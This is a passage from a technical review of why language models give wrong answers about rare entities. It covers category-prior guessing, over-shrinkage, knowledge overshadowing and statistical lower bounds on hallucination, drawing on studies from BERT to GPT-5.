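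Poor reference pages have a similar effect on descriptions, because a checker can't confirm a true claim that the page leaves out. GPT-5 wrote that a tropical storm called Edouard brought heavy rainfall, which the storm's Wikipedia page did not confirm but other pages did. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't cover. As Wikipedia's coverage thinned, the share of GPT-5-mini's claims that the checker could confirm fell from 88.6% to 78.6%. Among claims that the checker could either confirm or refute, the share that were true fell by at most 1.1 percentage points for any of the three models tested. For subjects with no Wikipedia page, web evidence supported 57.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims and contradicted 0.6%. The evidence didn't settle the remaining 41.8%, which could be true but obscure, or made up.

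RIDIC allows a partial check because Braslavski and colleagues repeated their scoring with extra pages from a Wikipedia search. GPT-5's gap between popular and rare rivers then narrowed from 0.24 to 0.13, mostly because the score for popular rivers fell from 0.74 to 0.66. More evidence can't make a true claim false, so the extra pages must have caused the checker, a small model that was given only five passages for each claim, to make mistakes. The score for rare rivers rose by only 0.03. It would probably have risen more if the study had included rivers with very short Wikipedia articles, which it left out for lack of evidence. These make up more than half of all rivers with an English page.

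These problems don't explain away the decline. PopQA and *Head-to-Tail* have reference answers that don't depend on the length of a Wikipedia page, and *Head-to-Tail* also added details, such as a book's year of publication, where a name might be ambiguous. Accuracy still falls in both. The same is true of the river lengths. How steeply accuracy falls is much less certain, especially among the rarest entities, where page views barely correlate with mentions.

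### Where the wrong answers go

A curve of accuracy against popularity counts all wrong answers equally, whatever kind of mistake they are. *Head-to-Tail* gives some examples of GPT-4's mistakes. Asked for the profession of TJ Singh, who did visual effects for the film *John Carter*, GPT-4 answered "actor", which is typical of people known for films. It attributed *Choke*, a 1996 book by Stuart Woods, to Chuck Palahniuk, who published a much more famous novel with that title in 2001. It said Josef Kittler earned his doctorate at the University of Surrey, where he is a professor, but he earned it at Cambridge. Only the first mistake looks like a guess from the category.

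The shape of the curve doesn't help either, because correct shrinkage also produces a sigmoid. If a river has n independent reports, each with noise variance s², the right weight on direct evidence is

w = A/(A + s²/n) = σ(ln n + ln(A/s²))

With the traveller's guesses from the earlier example, w is 0.2 for one report, 0.5 for four and 0.8 for sixteen. A model that always used exactly this weight would still be less accurate about entities with fewer mentions, so falling accuracy alone doesn't show over-shrinkage.

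*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts the errors of Llama 3 8B into those that draw on something the model associates with the subject and those that don't. For the least-viewed subjects, 5% of answers were right, 1% were errors based on an association and 94% were errors without one. For the most-viewed subjects, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. So errors about rare subjects seem to depend very little on what the model has learned about the individual. They could still follow a pattern, because the model can guess what is typical of a category without knowing about its individual members.

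River lengths would be a good place to look for a pull toward the average. GPT-5's typical error of 99 km on rare rivers doesn't show whether it made long rivers too short and short ones too long, or whether it beat a guess of the average length for each region. Braslavski and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could regress the Wikidata lengths on GPT-5's estimates within each region and check whether the slope for rare rivers is above 1.

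## Are the wrong answers really pulled toward the category?

Since 2019, researchers have found a fair amount of evidence that models fill in facts from the category. Over-shrinkage also requires that models underuse the information they have about the individual. There is less evidence of this, and much of it involves wrong answers that have little to do with any category.

### Answers that a name gives away

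Poerner and colleagues published a small table of BERT's answers about the native languages of five French-speaking actors, including Daniel Ceccaldi. BERT got only Jean Marais's right. It gave Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

To see how much such guessing had contributed to BERT's scores, they took the questions that Petroni and colleagues had used and removed those whose answer a name gives away. The first filter removed questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. These made up 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. For questions about people, the second filter took the first name and the surname separately and asked BERT in which language, city or country each was common. It removed the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three guesses for either name.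 This removed more than half of the questions about native language and nationality.

They also tested a version of BERT that received a vector (a list of numbers) in place of the entity's name. The vector summarises the entity's links and surrounding words in Wikipedia.

| | All questions | After the first filter | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with the name | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
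| BERT with the vector instead | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

The second row shows that the remaining questions were harder only for a system that relied on names, not harder in general. These figures show that BERT could have guessed many of its right answers, but they don't show what it answered when it was wrong. The only evidence on that is the five actors, whom Poerner and colleagues chose as illustrations.

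Given only Sylvia Lopez's vector, BERT correctly answered that her native language was French. Given both her vector and her name, it went back to Spanish. The name outweighed information that was enough on its own to produce the right answer, as would happen with over-shrinkage. But the vector may have encoded only that she appeared in French films, not her native language. In that case, BERT relied on the worse of two reference classes, people with Spanish-sounding names rather than French film actors.

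### Different facts, same answers

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, compared BERT's answers on two sets of questions about the same 41 kinds of fact. In the set from Petroni and colleagues, a few answers are right again and again. Cao and colleagues built the other set so that every answer to a given kind of question was right equally often. BERT's answers hardly changed:

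| | Original set | Even set |
|---|---|---|
| True answers covered by the five most common ones | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| BERT's answers covered by its five most common ones | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| BERT's answers that were right | 30.4% | 16.5% |

Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, so that BERT had to predict, for example, where an unnamed person was born. This measures a category prior directly, though the category is very broad: everyone with a birthplace. For more than half of the kinds of fact, BERT's probabilities with the subject hidden correlated above 0.6 with its answers to the real questions. They describe BERT's method as "guided guessing", in which the subject has only a moderate influence.

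The wording of a question could matter more than its meaning. BERT named a person's workplace correctly 11% of the time when the test sentence said the person "used to work in" a place, but 40% of the time when it said the person "was born in" it. The second wording happened to bring up cities that were common answers in the test.

All this is strong evidence that BERT guessed from the category, but weaker evidence that it did so too much. Cao and colleagues made every answer equally common, which filled their set with unusual cases. Estimates for unusual cases look too ordinary even when they are shrunk toward the typical value by exactly the right amount, and BERT had no information about how the questions were selected. It also had to pick a single answer each time, which by itself concentrates answers on the common values. BERT did make some use of the subjects. Always giving the most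 common answer would have been right for only 1.7% of the even set, about a tenth of BERT's score, although some of the difference may again come from names that hint at the answer.

Whether BERT neglected direct evidence depends on whether it had any. Elazar and colleagues therefore used facts from a database built on Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text, so the text should have stated each fact in some form. They examined 32 models, most of them versions of BERT, and estimated how three simple properties of the text affected the answers. Retraining every model on altered text would have cost too much. Instead they compared cases that were as similar as possible apart from the property in question. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that a model produces a particular answer:

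| Property of the training text | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| It contains the exact sentence with this answer | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| This answer is the most common one with this wording | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| This answer is the one that occurs most often with this subject | 18.5 | 19.8 |

The middle row shows a pull toward the category. After words like "was born in", the model gives the place that most often follows them, whoever the subject is. The text also contained the true birthplace, which is a reason to suspect over-shrinkage, although a fact stated once, in an unusual way, may not deserve much weight.

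The effect in the last row is larger, but it comes from a different kind of mistake. Barack Obama's name occurs more often with Chicago than with any other place, so a model that follows this count says he was born in Chicago instead of Hawaii. The model is applying information about Obama himself to the wrong question, not filling in what is typical of politicians.

These estimates depend on the assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both the text and the answers. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test it.

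### People who do not exist

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, studied slightly newer models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They collected separate examples of answers that a model recalls, infers from a superficial cue, or guesses.

They first tested consistency by asking for each fact in several wordings. They counted an answer as confident only if it was among the model's top three for at least five of the wordings, and as guesswork otherwise. To find answers based on superficial cues, they invented people, about whom a model can't have memorised anything, and kept the confident answers that a single cue explained. The cue could be the name, as when a model makes Kye Ji-Su a citizen of South Korea, or the wording, as when a model says that Adam Doe was born in London because London so often follows "was born in". They counted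 an answer as recall only if it was confident and correct, its subject had enough Wikipedia page views, and no such cue explained it.

They applied these criteria to 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. For 510 of them, the model could probably have produced the answer from a name or the wording. For 365, the subject was so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

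Recall and guessing also looked different inside the models. Saynova and colleagues disrupted a model's internal representation of the subject, then restored it at one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. For recalled facts, layers in the middle of the network mattered most. For guesses and answers based on superficial cues, late layers at the last word of the prompt played an important part.

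The invented people make this a clean demonstration of category guessing, but like the invented entities of Lu and colleagues, they can't show over-shrinkage. The sorting has no group for answers that combine a faint memory with a guess, which matter most for rare entities. The internal differences might help with those answers. If the middle layers carried a trace of the true birthplace while the late layers produced the typical one, it would be much easier to say that the model had neglected that trace.

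Other studies start from the names that models make up. *NameBERT* (2026) used 1,041 questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, whose answers are people's names. GPT-4o answered 33.6% of them correctly. The wrong names had largely the same mix of origins as the right ones. English names were not too common among the errors, as they would have been if GPT-4o tended to substitute an English name when it couldn't recall a Japanese one. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports a similar result for academic-paper authors whom three models invented. The origins of their surnames roughly matched those of 715,837 surnames from 1.9 million papers, although Korean names were 1.8 times as common as expected among the ones DeepSeek invented.

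Both results are evidence against a pull toward the largest group. They don't rule out a pull toward a smaller one, because they only compare totals. GPT-4o might have answered a question about a Japanese chemist with the name of a better-known Japanese chemist, or it might have drawn a name from the overall mix regardless of the question. The totals would be the same either way. Comparing the origins of the correct and incorrect names for each question would distinguish the two explanations.

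### When a common answer drowns out a rare one

In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where one part of a question suppresses another and the model merges two true facts into a false one. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text constructed so that every statement was true. Such complete control over the evidence helps show when a model has given direct evidence too little weight.

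The text contained pairs of patterns that share most of their words. "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" give the idea, although most of the training text consisted of random tokens. If the first pattern is far more common, the model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". Zhang and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

R = p(common answer | rare prompt) / p(common answer | common prompt)

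R is 0 if the model always tells the two patterns apart, and 1 if the distinctive word makes no difference. In experiments where the first pattern was 2 to 100 times as common as the second, R rose in proportion to the logarithm of that ratio, so going from 2 to 10 raises R as much as going from 10 to 50. R also rose when the patterns shared more of their words and when the models were larger.

As R approaches 1, the model's answer approaches the one it would give from the shared words alone, so the weight on the distinctive word approaches zero. That weight should have been close to one, because the distinctive word fully determined the answer in this text. This result fits the definition of over-shrinkage and shows that training on true statements can produce it.

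It is less clear how far this applies to rare entities, because the "group" here is a set of sentences with the same wording, which is not much like a category of people or rivers. In one example from real language, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea named Kim Jong Un. This looks like the effect of his very strong link to "North Korea" rather than a guess based on the category, since he is not a singer.

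The effect of model size also suggests that overshadowing is not the main reason for errors about rare entities. If it were, larger models should do worse on these entities, but Smith and colleagues found that they do better on scholarly references, and other tests of obscure facts show the same pattern. A larger model could still store more rare facts and be more easily misled when a rare fact shares most of its wording with a popular one, but then overshadowing would explain only part of the errors.

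Zhang and colleagues also tried to undo the effect in existing models. Their method masks words in the prompt to find the ones the model is neglecting, then adjusts the model's probabilities so that these words count for more. Accuracy rose by 27.9% on their own test of overshadowing, and by 13.1% and 18.3% on two others. This comes close to a slope test, because if moving answers further from the prior makes them more accurate, they were too close to it. But all three tests consist of questions on which the familiar answer is wrong, so moving away from it would help even if the model gave the prior the right weight on ordinary questions.

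### Facts that models know but do not use

Current models also neglect facts that they can state when somebody asks for them. The test by Hu and colleagues, in which a single fact decides between two similar scientists, has 2,925 questions. Each comes with two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist, so the results show how often a model erred although it knew what it needed:

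| Model and amount of reasoning | Errors on all questions | Errors when it knew both facts | Errors otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, none | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 2.6% | 27.3% |
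| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% |

(Gemini's low error rates may be misleading, because Gemini helped write the questions.)

Knowing the facts reduces the errors a lot but doesn't eliminate them. In the first row, 61% of the errors were on questions where Claude had answered both separate questions correctly. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles into the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. So the models can compare two people when the prompt supplies their details, but they have more trouble when they must recall the details themselves. Additional reasoning removed over 70% of the errors for Claude and DeepSeek. This pattern fits failed recall better than a settled preference for the wrong answer.

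These models gave direct evidence too little weight, but the category did not pull them away from it. Both candidates are scientists whom Hu and colleagues paired for their similarity, so what is typical of scientists favours neither.

Their own explanation is about how often the training text contains each association. For a wrong answer and a right one, they derive that

P(wrong) / P(right) ≳ (f_wrong / f_right) × (c_wrong / c_right)

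where f is the frequency of the association behind each answer and c is how confidently that association leads to the answer. If the wrong association is common enough, it wins. But the derivation assumes that the details in the prompt do not shift the odds between the two candidates, which amounts to giving that evidence a weight of zero from the start. It describes what follows from neglecting the evidence without explaining why a model would neglect it. Hu and colleagues say that they could not measure the frequencies either, since the training text of these models is private.

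The models did not simply prefer the more famous person. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, and every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the others. One likely reason is that the deciding fact rules out the wrong candidate, and models are more likely to know such a fact about a famous person. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from narrower associations, between a person and an institution, an award or a field.

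In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that fame did mislead models. They asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which of two entities had the larger value for attributes such as river length, building height and city population, and separately asked for the figures. The models would have done substantially better if they had always picked the entity for which they gave the larger figure. Some small models gave more accurate figures than much larger ones but still made worse choices.

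To find out what the models were following instead, Lehmann and colleagues put together a balanced set of pairs. In it, each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues. They then divided a model's accuracy when a cue pointed the right way by its accuracy when the cue pointed the wrong way:

| Cue | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|
| Which entity the question names first | Almost 2 in the worst case, and in every model higher than for the next two cues |
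| Which entity is more popular | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Which name has closer links to words like "longest" | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Which entity has the larger figure in the model's own answers | Up to about 1.5, in the largest models |

For the smallest models, a formula using only the first three cues predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did. The 32-billion-parameter models relied on their figures more when the figures were accurate. Writing out the reasoning made models of every size use their figures more.

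Popularity works here much like a category prior. Famous rivers tend to be longer, so picking the more famous one is reasonable for a model that lacks the lengths. The balanced set deliberately removes this advantage, so part of the harm it measures would be a benefit on ordinary questions. A model that has the right lengths has no reason to use popularity, and no model has a reason to follow the order of the names, which carries no information. Since order misled every model more than popularity did, much of what displaced the direct evidence was arbitrary and unrelated to what is typical.

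### Names against examples

None of these experiments varies the amount of direct evidence about a case and checks whether the weight changes as it should. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) does this for numerical predictions. Ma, Chen and colleagues gave five models a few rows from a scientific dataset and asked for the missing value in another row. The rows are the direct evidence, and the column names act as a prior because they identify the quantities involved.

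Across 20 datasets, column names helped most when there were few rows. Adding them raised the median R² (roughly the share of the variation that the predictions explain) by 0.34 with five rows but only 0.04 with 100, which is how borrowing strength should work. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed nearly all the benefit, and names from an unrelated field made predictions slightly worse.

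Ma and colleagues then set the names against the rows. How far a beam bends depends much more on its depth than on its width. They showed the models examples of beams whose depth and width were equal, which could not reveal this, and asked about beams with unequal sides. Then they exchanged the two sides and asked again. The score for each such pair is

T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)]

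where ŷ is the model's prediction, f is the true formula, and u and v are the two sides. T is 1 if the predictions follow the names, −1 if they follow the formula with the two roles exchanged, and 0 if they favour neither. Next they replaced some of the examples with beams that behaved as if width and depth had changed places.

In 12 tasks of this kind that used neutral labels instead of names, the median score fell from 0 to −0.86 once all five examples supported the exchanged roles. With the real names, it started at 0.89 and fell only to −0.24. The share of the prediction that came from the names, roughly 1 − w, averaged 0.43. It ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, so models differ widely in how much a prior affects their predictions.

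A high share can be consistent with proper updating. To check whether the models updated properly, Ma and colleagues increased the number of examples to 20 and compared the predictions with a simple Bayesian observer. The names set the observer's starting odds, and each contradicting example then multiplies the odds by the same factor, with or without names. A model over-shrinks if examples count for less when names are present. No model did so by this measure. For four of the five models, an example counted for 1.01 to 1.35 times as much with names as without, and none of these ratios was clearly different from 1. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the ratio was 2.2, so when names were present, the model moved toward the contradicting examples faster than the observer would.

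The measure is limited, however, because it compares each model with itself. The contradicting examples followed an exact formula, so a single one would have been enough to overrule the names for an observer who trusted the data completely. Gemini 3 Flash began about 92% in favour of the names, and each contradicting example changed the odds by a factor of only about 1.5, so it would take roughly six to reach even odds. In a task about the strength of soil, the median prediction still followed the names when all five examples contradicted them. This is severe over-shrinkage if the data are exact, but it could be reasonable caution if they might contain mislabelled columns or faulty measurements, as real data do.

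All the evidence was in the prompt, as in the earlier experiment with line lengths, so these results may not apply to what models learned in training.

### The test that these studies leave out

None of these studies ran the slope test separately for popular and rare entities. Lehmann and colleagues came closest. They collected the models' figures, the true values and a popularity score for up to 1,000 entities of each kind, so one could regress the true values on the models' figures within bands of popularity without asking the models new questions. But they selected the most popular entities of each kind, so even the lowest band would leave out most rare ones. The river lengths that Braslavski and colleagues collected include less popular entities.

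Random errors in the reference lengths would make the slope less precise but would not bias it, because the regression predicts those lengths. A few gross errors, like the 1.6-mile Chicago River, could still distort it, so logarithms and a method that limits the influence of outliers would be safer. Arbitrary guessing is a bigger problem because it lowers the slope. A model that over-shrinks what it knows and also guesses at random could have a slope near 1, which would hide the over-shrinkage. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers would remove some of that randomness and make over-shrinkage easier to see.

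## Why does training produce category guesses?

Training rewards a model for learning what is typical of a category before it learns anything about individual members. The less often the training text mentions a member, the longer the model stays at that stage, so it may never learn the specific facts about a rare entity. But training also produces confident wrong answers that are not typical of any category, and the best-known mathematical account of hallucination is about facts that have no typical value.

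### The category comes first

Suppose a model early in training has to predict the token after "was born in" in a sentence about a particular woman. If it spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, the penalty for the right one is ln 50,000, or about 10.8. Once it has learned that a city comes next and gives 800 cities equal probability, the penalty falls to ln 800, or about 6.7 (treating each city as one token). The model can learn this from any sentence about a person's birthplace, and learning it improves its predictions for all such sentences. Learning where this woman was born would remove the remaining 6.7, but the model can learn that only from sentences about her. If the text describes 10,000 people equally often, only one birthplace sentence in 10,000 is about her.

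The penalty falls as the model gives the true answer more probability, whether or not that answer is typical. In the invented category from earlier, 80% of men with Italian names were born in Italy and 5% in Argentina. Once a model has learned these shares, remembering that one man was born in Italy lowers the penalty by only 0.2 (−ln 0.8), while remembering an exception, such as a man born in Argentina, lowers it by 3.0 (−ln 0.05). A model gets the lowest expected penalty on new text by weighting each piece of evidence correctly.

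Over-shrinkage can still arise, because training changes the parameters in small steps. As a simplified picture, suppose a model's estimate of a river's length starts at the regional average M, and each mention of the reported length z closes a fraction η of the remaining gap. After n mentions, the estimate is

M + w(z − M), where w = 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ

If η is 0.05, the weight on direct evidence is 0.05 after one mention, 0.19 after four and 0.56 after sixteen. This weight depends on the number of mentions, not their quality. A single survey report gets 0.05 when it should get 0.8, while sixteen copies of one traveller's guess get 0.56 when they should get 0.2. Small steps can therefore cause too little shrinkage as well as too much.

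### Three phases of learning

Real networks learn less neatly than this, but in experiments they follow the same order. For *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six randomly chosen attributes. Each attribute had 25 sentence patterns. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept the other five for testing, so a model could not pass by memorising sentences.

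They compared the models with a "no knowledge" baseline, which is the lowest average penalty possible for a model that knows how common each value is but nothing about individuals. With 800 possible birthplaces, 200 universities and so on, it works out at about 6.8 per attribute. Training went through three phases:

- The model quickly learned the overall distribution of values and reached the baseline.
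- Its performance then stayed at the baseline, with almost no correct answers about individuals. This plateau lasted nearly in proportion to the number of people.
- Finally, it began to connect people with their own attributes.

During the plateau, a model's answers come entirely from the category prior. The training text contains plenty of direct evidence by then, but the model gives it almost no weight.

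Zucchet and colleagues traced the plateau to attention, the part of the network that controls which earlier words influence a prediction. To learn a person's birthplace, the model has to connect it with the person's name, but early in training it attends mainly to the words that identify the attribute. The researchers tested this explanation by training a new model with attention patterns copied from another model. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the other model's plateau, but when they came from very early in training, it learned more slowly than with untrained patterns. Learning what usually follows "was born in" therefore delays learning about individuals, at least for a while.

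The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The frequent people probably help the model develop a mechanism for recall, which then works for everyone. But the model still learns facts about the rare people last, and it learned less overall when the distribution was too uneven. The best results came from training on a small group first and then on everyone equally.

Chang and colleagues (2024), whose work Zucchet and colleagues discuss, report that each time a model encounters a fact in training, the probability it assigns to that fact rises a little, and the gain then fades until the next encounter. If so, a few mentions spread over a long training run teach the model even less than the simple formula suggests.

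The model also began to hallucinate in the third phase. When the researchers asked about people who were not in the training text, the best possible response was the overall distribution, which the model had already learned. But as soon as it started learning facts about individuals, it also started giving high probability to particular wrong values for people it had not seen, though with less confidence than for people it had. The invented names carry no information about the attributes, and all values are equally common, so no answer is typical and these errors are not category guesses. The model should have given an unfamiliar name no weight, but it treated the name as evidence, which is the opposite of over-shrinkage.

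### Typical facts and exceptions

Because the attributes in those biographies were random, the experiment can't show how a model handles somebody who differs from a strong pattern. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) had earlier tested such exceptions in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* They trained a one-layer version of BERT, deliberately too small to store everything, on artificial facts about groups of entities. Most members of a group shared certain attributes, just as most birds can fly, but some had different ones.

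When the training text contained each fact once, the model got essentially all of the typical facts right and about 80% of the exceptions. With ten copies of each exception, it got all the exceptions right, but its accuracy on typical facts fell to about 90%. Kassner and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of fact compete for limited memory. They also suggest that a model doesn't need to store a typical fact for each member of a category, since it can infer the fact from the other members.

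This could plausibly cause over-shrinkage. Learning an exception helps the model more than learning a typical fact, but the exception needs its own space in memory, and the model may not learn it from a single mention. The 20% of exceptions that the model got wrong would be clear examples of over-shrinkage if its answers were typical of the group. In a separate test with facts that followed no pattern, the same small model got almost none right if they occurred fewer than 15 times, and about 80% if they occurred 100 times. Current models have far more room, but their training text also contains far more facts.

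### A lower limit on errors

Other research concerns how many errors a model must make, however well it learns. It starts with the missing mass, which is the probability that the next statement from the same source as the training text will contain a fact that has not appeared in that text. Nobody can count absent facts, but the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, approximates the missing mass by the share of statements in the text whose fact appears exactly once.

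We can see why this works by removing one statement at random from the text. The remaining text lacks that statement's fact only if the fact appeared once, so the chance of this is exactly the share of statements whose fact appears only once. The next statement from the source has nearly the same chance of containing a fact that isn't in the text.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this to language models. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. They prove that, with 99% probability,

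hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

where F is the number of true facts, H the number of plausible falsehoods and n the number of documents in the training text. A calibrated model has to leave some probability for facts it has not seen, because the source will go on producing them. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false.

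Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to text that includes "I don't know". They turn the model into a classifier. Half of the test statements are true and half are random plausible errors, and the classifier accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They show that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

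where V is the number of valid answers and δ measures miscalibration. If nothing in the text separates true birthdays from false ones, the classifier is wrong about half the time and the model's error rate approaches 100%.

The term δ is the gap between how often the model's own statements pass the threshold and how often statements from the training source do. It should be small after pretraining, because if it were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor would lower the training penalty, and training would normally have made that change already.

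Birthdays make a good example, because one obituary may be the only text that gives a person's date. Suppose the training text has 100 million statements of birthdays. Ten million people appear eight times each, and another 20 million appear once. Two thirds of the people are once-seen, but they account for only 20% of the statements, and this second figure is the one that matters. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

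error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the once-seen share, N is the number of statements, and E is the number of wrong dates for each person, which is 364. The bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%, less any miscalibration. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact. With only 1,000 statements, the third term would be above 2 and the bound would be useless.

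The number of once-seen birthdays only indicates how often the model will be asked about someone whose birthday was not in its training data. A model could memorize all 20 million once-seen birthdays perfectly and still make these errors about other people.

The bound also applies only to calibrated models, which in practice are models that have been pretrained but not post-trained. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could move a model toward this behavior, although scoring rules that reward guessing discourage it.

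### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this on bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the previous one. They took 20,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often each fact was repeated. They trained models on 5,000 draws from these facts and counted how many of the models' statements were false.

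As the once-seen share rose from 0 to 80%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 45% but stayed well below the once-seen share, which the bound allows because miscalibration rose too. Gemini, given over 1,000 invented statements in its prompt and asked for more, also hallucinated more as the once-seen share rose. But when repetition followed a bell curve, the once-seen share varied only between about 70 and 90%, and its relationship with hallucination was weak in the bigram models and absent in Gemini.

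Miao and Kearns also counted some of the training examples twice, which left the once-seen share unchanged but made the bigram models overconfident about those examples. This cut hallucinations by up to half. They suggest that developers, who usually remove duplicates from training text, might put some back. The model would then repeat more of its training text, which is fine for facts such as birthdays but less so for most other writing.

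Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found a simpler condition that does not involve calibration. A model's innovation rate is the total probability it gives to statements that are not in its training text. If the text contains only true statements, a hallucination must be one of these, so there is no hallucination without innovation. The converse nearly holds as well. Suppose that at most K statements are true, that U statements are unseen, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Each one then has at most a K/U chance of being true, which gives

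expected hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/U)

True statements are a tiny share of all possible statements, so almost every new statement the model makes is false. One of the earlier bounds weakened as the training text grew, so enough text might still have eliminated hallucination. In this framework, more text does not help a model that keeps making new statements.

The experiment used models of the same simple type, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. When more of a model's output was new, human and automated judges found that more of it did not read like a review. This shows that small models write gibberish when they depart from their training text, which is quite different from stating false facts.

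### Facts with a pattern and facts without one

All these results assume that the possible answers to an unseen question are equally likely. Kalai and colleagues suppose that each right answer is an independent, uniformly random choice, and Das and Srivastava require every unseen statement to be equally likely to be true. A category prior is useful only when this assumption is false. For example, a man with an Italian name is much more likely to have been born in Italy than in Norway, even if the training data never states his birthplace.

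The two accounts fit together if the missing mass describes how often a model meets an unknown individual, and the category prior describes what happens next. Suppose that 20% of birthday statements and 20% of birthplace statements concern people whose fact the model has never seen, and that it knows all the others. A calibrated model samples its answer from the prior:

| | Birthdays | Birthplaces of men with Italian names |
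|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sampled answer is wrong | 99.7% | 35% |
| Chance that the single best guess is wrong | 99.7% | 20% |
| Overall error rate when sampling | 19.9% | 7% |
| Overall error rate with the best guess | 19.9% | 4% |

A pattern therefore makes errors rarer but concentrates them on a particular answer. Wrong birthdays are spread over the year, but when the model samples, nearly half of the wrong birthplaces are Italy, and when it gives its best guess, all of them are.

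Neither column contains any over-shrinkage, because the model has no direct evidence about these people. The bound doesn't explain errors about people whose birthplace the text gives a few times. Kalai and Vempala point out that no statistical law forces a model to get a fact wrong if the text states it more than once. They give the example of invented references to books and articles. Most publications appear in several places, so they argue that these inventions must have another cause, such as limited memory. The slow start in the biography experiments and the competition for memory in the small BERT are more likely explanations for errors about entities that are rare but not absent.

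### When context should change the answer

A model that has learned a category well should also recognise when a particular case departs from it. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested this with 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and "fast". They used ten sizes of Pythia and two of OLMo 3, families of models whose training text is public. For each prompt, they compared the probability of the feature with that of the most likely next word. They then checked whether the scores came out in a sensible order:

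| "Fast" should score higher after... | ...than after | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes with strong engines are | Airplanes are | 82% in the smallest model, about 50% in the largest |
| Airplanes are (or about equal) | Red airplanes are | 71% in the smallest model, up to 96% in larger ones |
| Red airplanes are | Airplanes with broken engines are | 45 to 58% |
| Airplanes with broken engines are | Slow airplanes are | 10 to 24% |

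Chance is 50%. The second row doesn't directly measure whether larger models are better at extending a feature to irrelevant variants such as red airplanes, because a model would also pass if it called airplanes fast and red airplanes slow. The first two rows may reflect the same change, with larger models more strongly favouring the bare statement "airplanes are fast" over every longer version, whether or not the added words matter. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise the general statement more strongly.

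The third row is closer to over-shrinkage. Broken engines are direct evidence about these airplanes, yet mentioning them lowered the score for "fast" no more reliably than mentioning red paint did. The last row may have a simpler explanation. "Slow" and "fast" often occur together, so the word "slow" could raise the probability of "fast" even where the result makes no sense.

How the training text expresses a feature seems to matter, but the evidence from the public models is weak. Pairs that the text mostly states as plain generalisations tended to do worse on these tests, but the correlations were between −0.04 and −0.14, and none was significant. One of the worst-performing pairs was "blueberries are rich in antioxidants", for which 67% of the sampled passages were plain statements, compared with a median of 0.7% for all pairs.

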